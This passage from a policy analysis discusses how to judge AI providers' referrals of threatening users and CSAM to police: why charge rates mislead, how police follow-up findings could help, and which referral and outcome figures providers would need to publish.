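Charges are an especially poor measure of threat referrals, because describing a murder to a chatbot may not be a crime. If an officer visits a user, finds a gun and gets a court order to remove it, the referral may have saved a life without producing a charge. The same is true if the officer warns the intended victim or takes the user to a hospital.

Most people who alarm a reviewer would never have hurt anyone, so the absence of violence after a referral doesn't show that the referral prevented it. A fairer test would compare users just above OpenAI's threshold for reporting with users just below it, whom the company banned but did not report. Serious violence is so rare that even this comparison might be inconclusive for years.

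Police findings from follow-up visits would be a quicker and more useful measure than charges. Police could record whether the user had a weapon, whether the intended victim was real, and whether there had been earlier threats. If they often found these things, it would show that reviewers were picking out people who deserved attention, even if prosecutors charged few of them. The findings would not show that the visits prevented anything, but they would distinguish a good referral threshold from a bad one.

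A good measure would also account for the work police set aside to handle referrals. Pizzuro complains that task forces have to give priority to CyberTips and so neglect more productive investigations. In the 90 days before his 2025 testimony, 229,482 US internet addresses shared known abuse files over peer-to-peer networks, which connect users' computers directly. Police were investigating 923 of them. He says 75 percent of such cases end in a successful prosecution.

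The comparison with 5 percent of CyberTips is unfair, because police choose which file-sharing cases to pursue and presumably choose strong ones. Pizzuro's group also wants Congress to give task forces more freedom to set their own priorities. Still, he is right that a weak report takes time away from other work, and an AI provider that sends thousands of them can do harm even if none of them accuses anyone falsely.

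If a company had a target for the share of its referrals that lead to charges, it could raise that share by referring only users who state a victim, a weapon and a date. It could then miss dangerous people, who may leave those details out, which is why OpenAI loosened its criteria. A target for the number of referrals would encourage companies to refer too many users, and police could end up with more reports like Amazon's, which gave them nothing to act on.

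### What a provider would have to publish

To show how often its referrals lead to charges, an AI provider would need to publish:

- how many different people it referred, with threats and CSAM counted separately and a breakdown by country
- how many accounts it banned for the same kinds of misuse without a referral
- how long it took from the first flag to the referral, and from the referral to the first police action
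- what happened next, from no action to a visit, an arrest, a charge or a conviction, with a separate count of cases where it doesn't know
- how many referrals turned out to be mistaken, and whether anyone came to harm during the police response
- how many users it reviewed but did not refer later committed serious violence, as far as it knows

These figures should follow the same group of people over time. Dividing this year's charges by this year's referrals would be misleading while referrals are growing quickly, because many cases would be too recent to have reached a prosecutor. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will come out soon after the period it covers, so any outcomes it includes will be provisional, and OpenAI would need to update them in later reports.

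Providers can already produce some of the figures. Google counts both the reports it makes and the accounts it reports, and OpenAI must know how many users it has banned and referred. Outcomes are harder to find out because police don't have to tell a company what they did. NCMEC asks police for feedback on CyberTips, but the law doesn't require them to give it. xAI's count of 244 arrests suggests that a company can learn at least some outcomes.

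Police have the rest of the information. Pfefferkorn's *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* recommends that they work with outside researchers to find out how many CyberTipline reports they investigate and how many lead to prosecutions. The same researchers could study threat referrals. They could follow every one because there are only a few hundred a quarter, which would be impossible with millions of CyberTipline reports.
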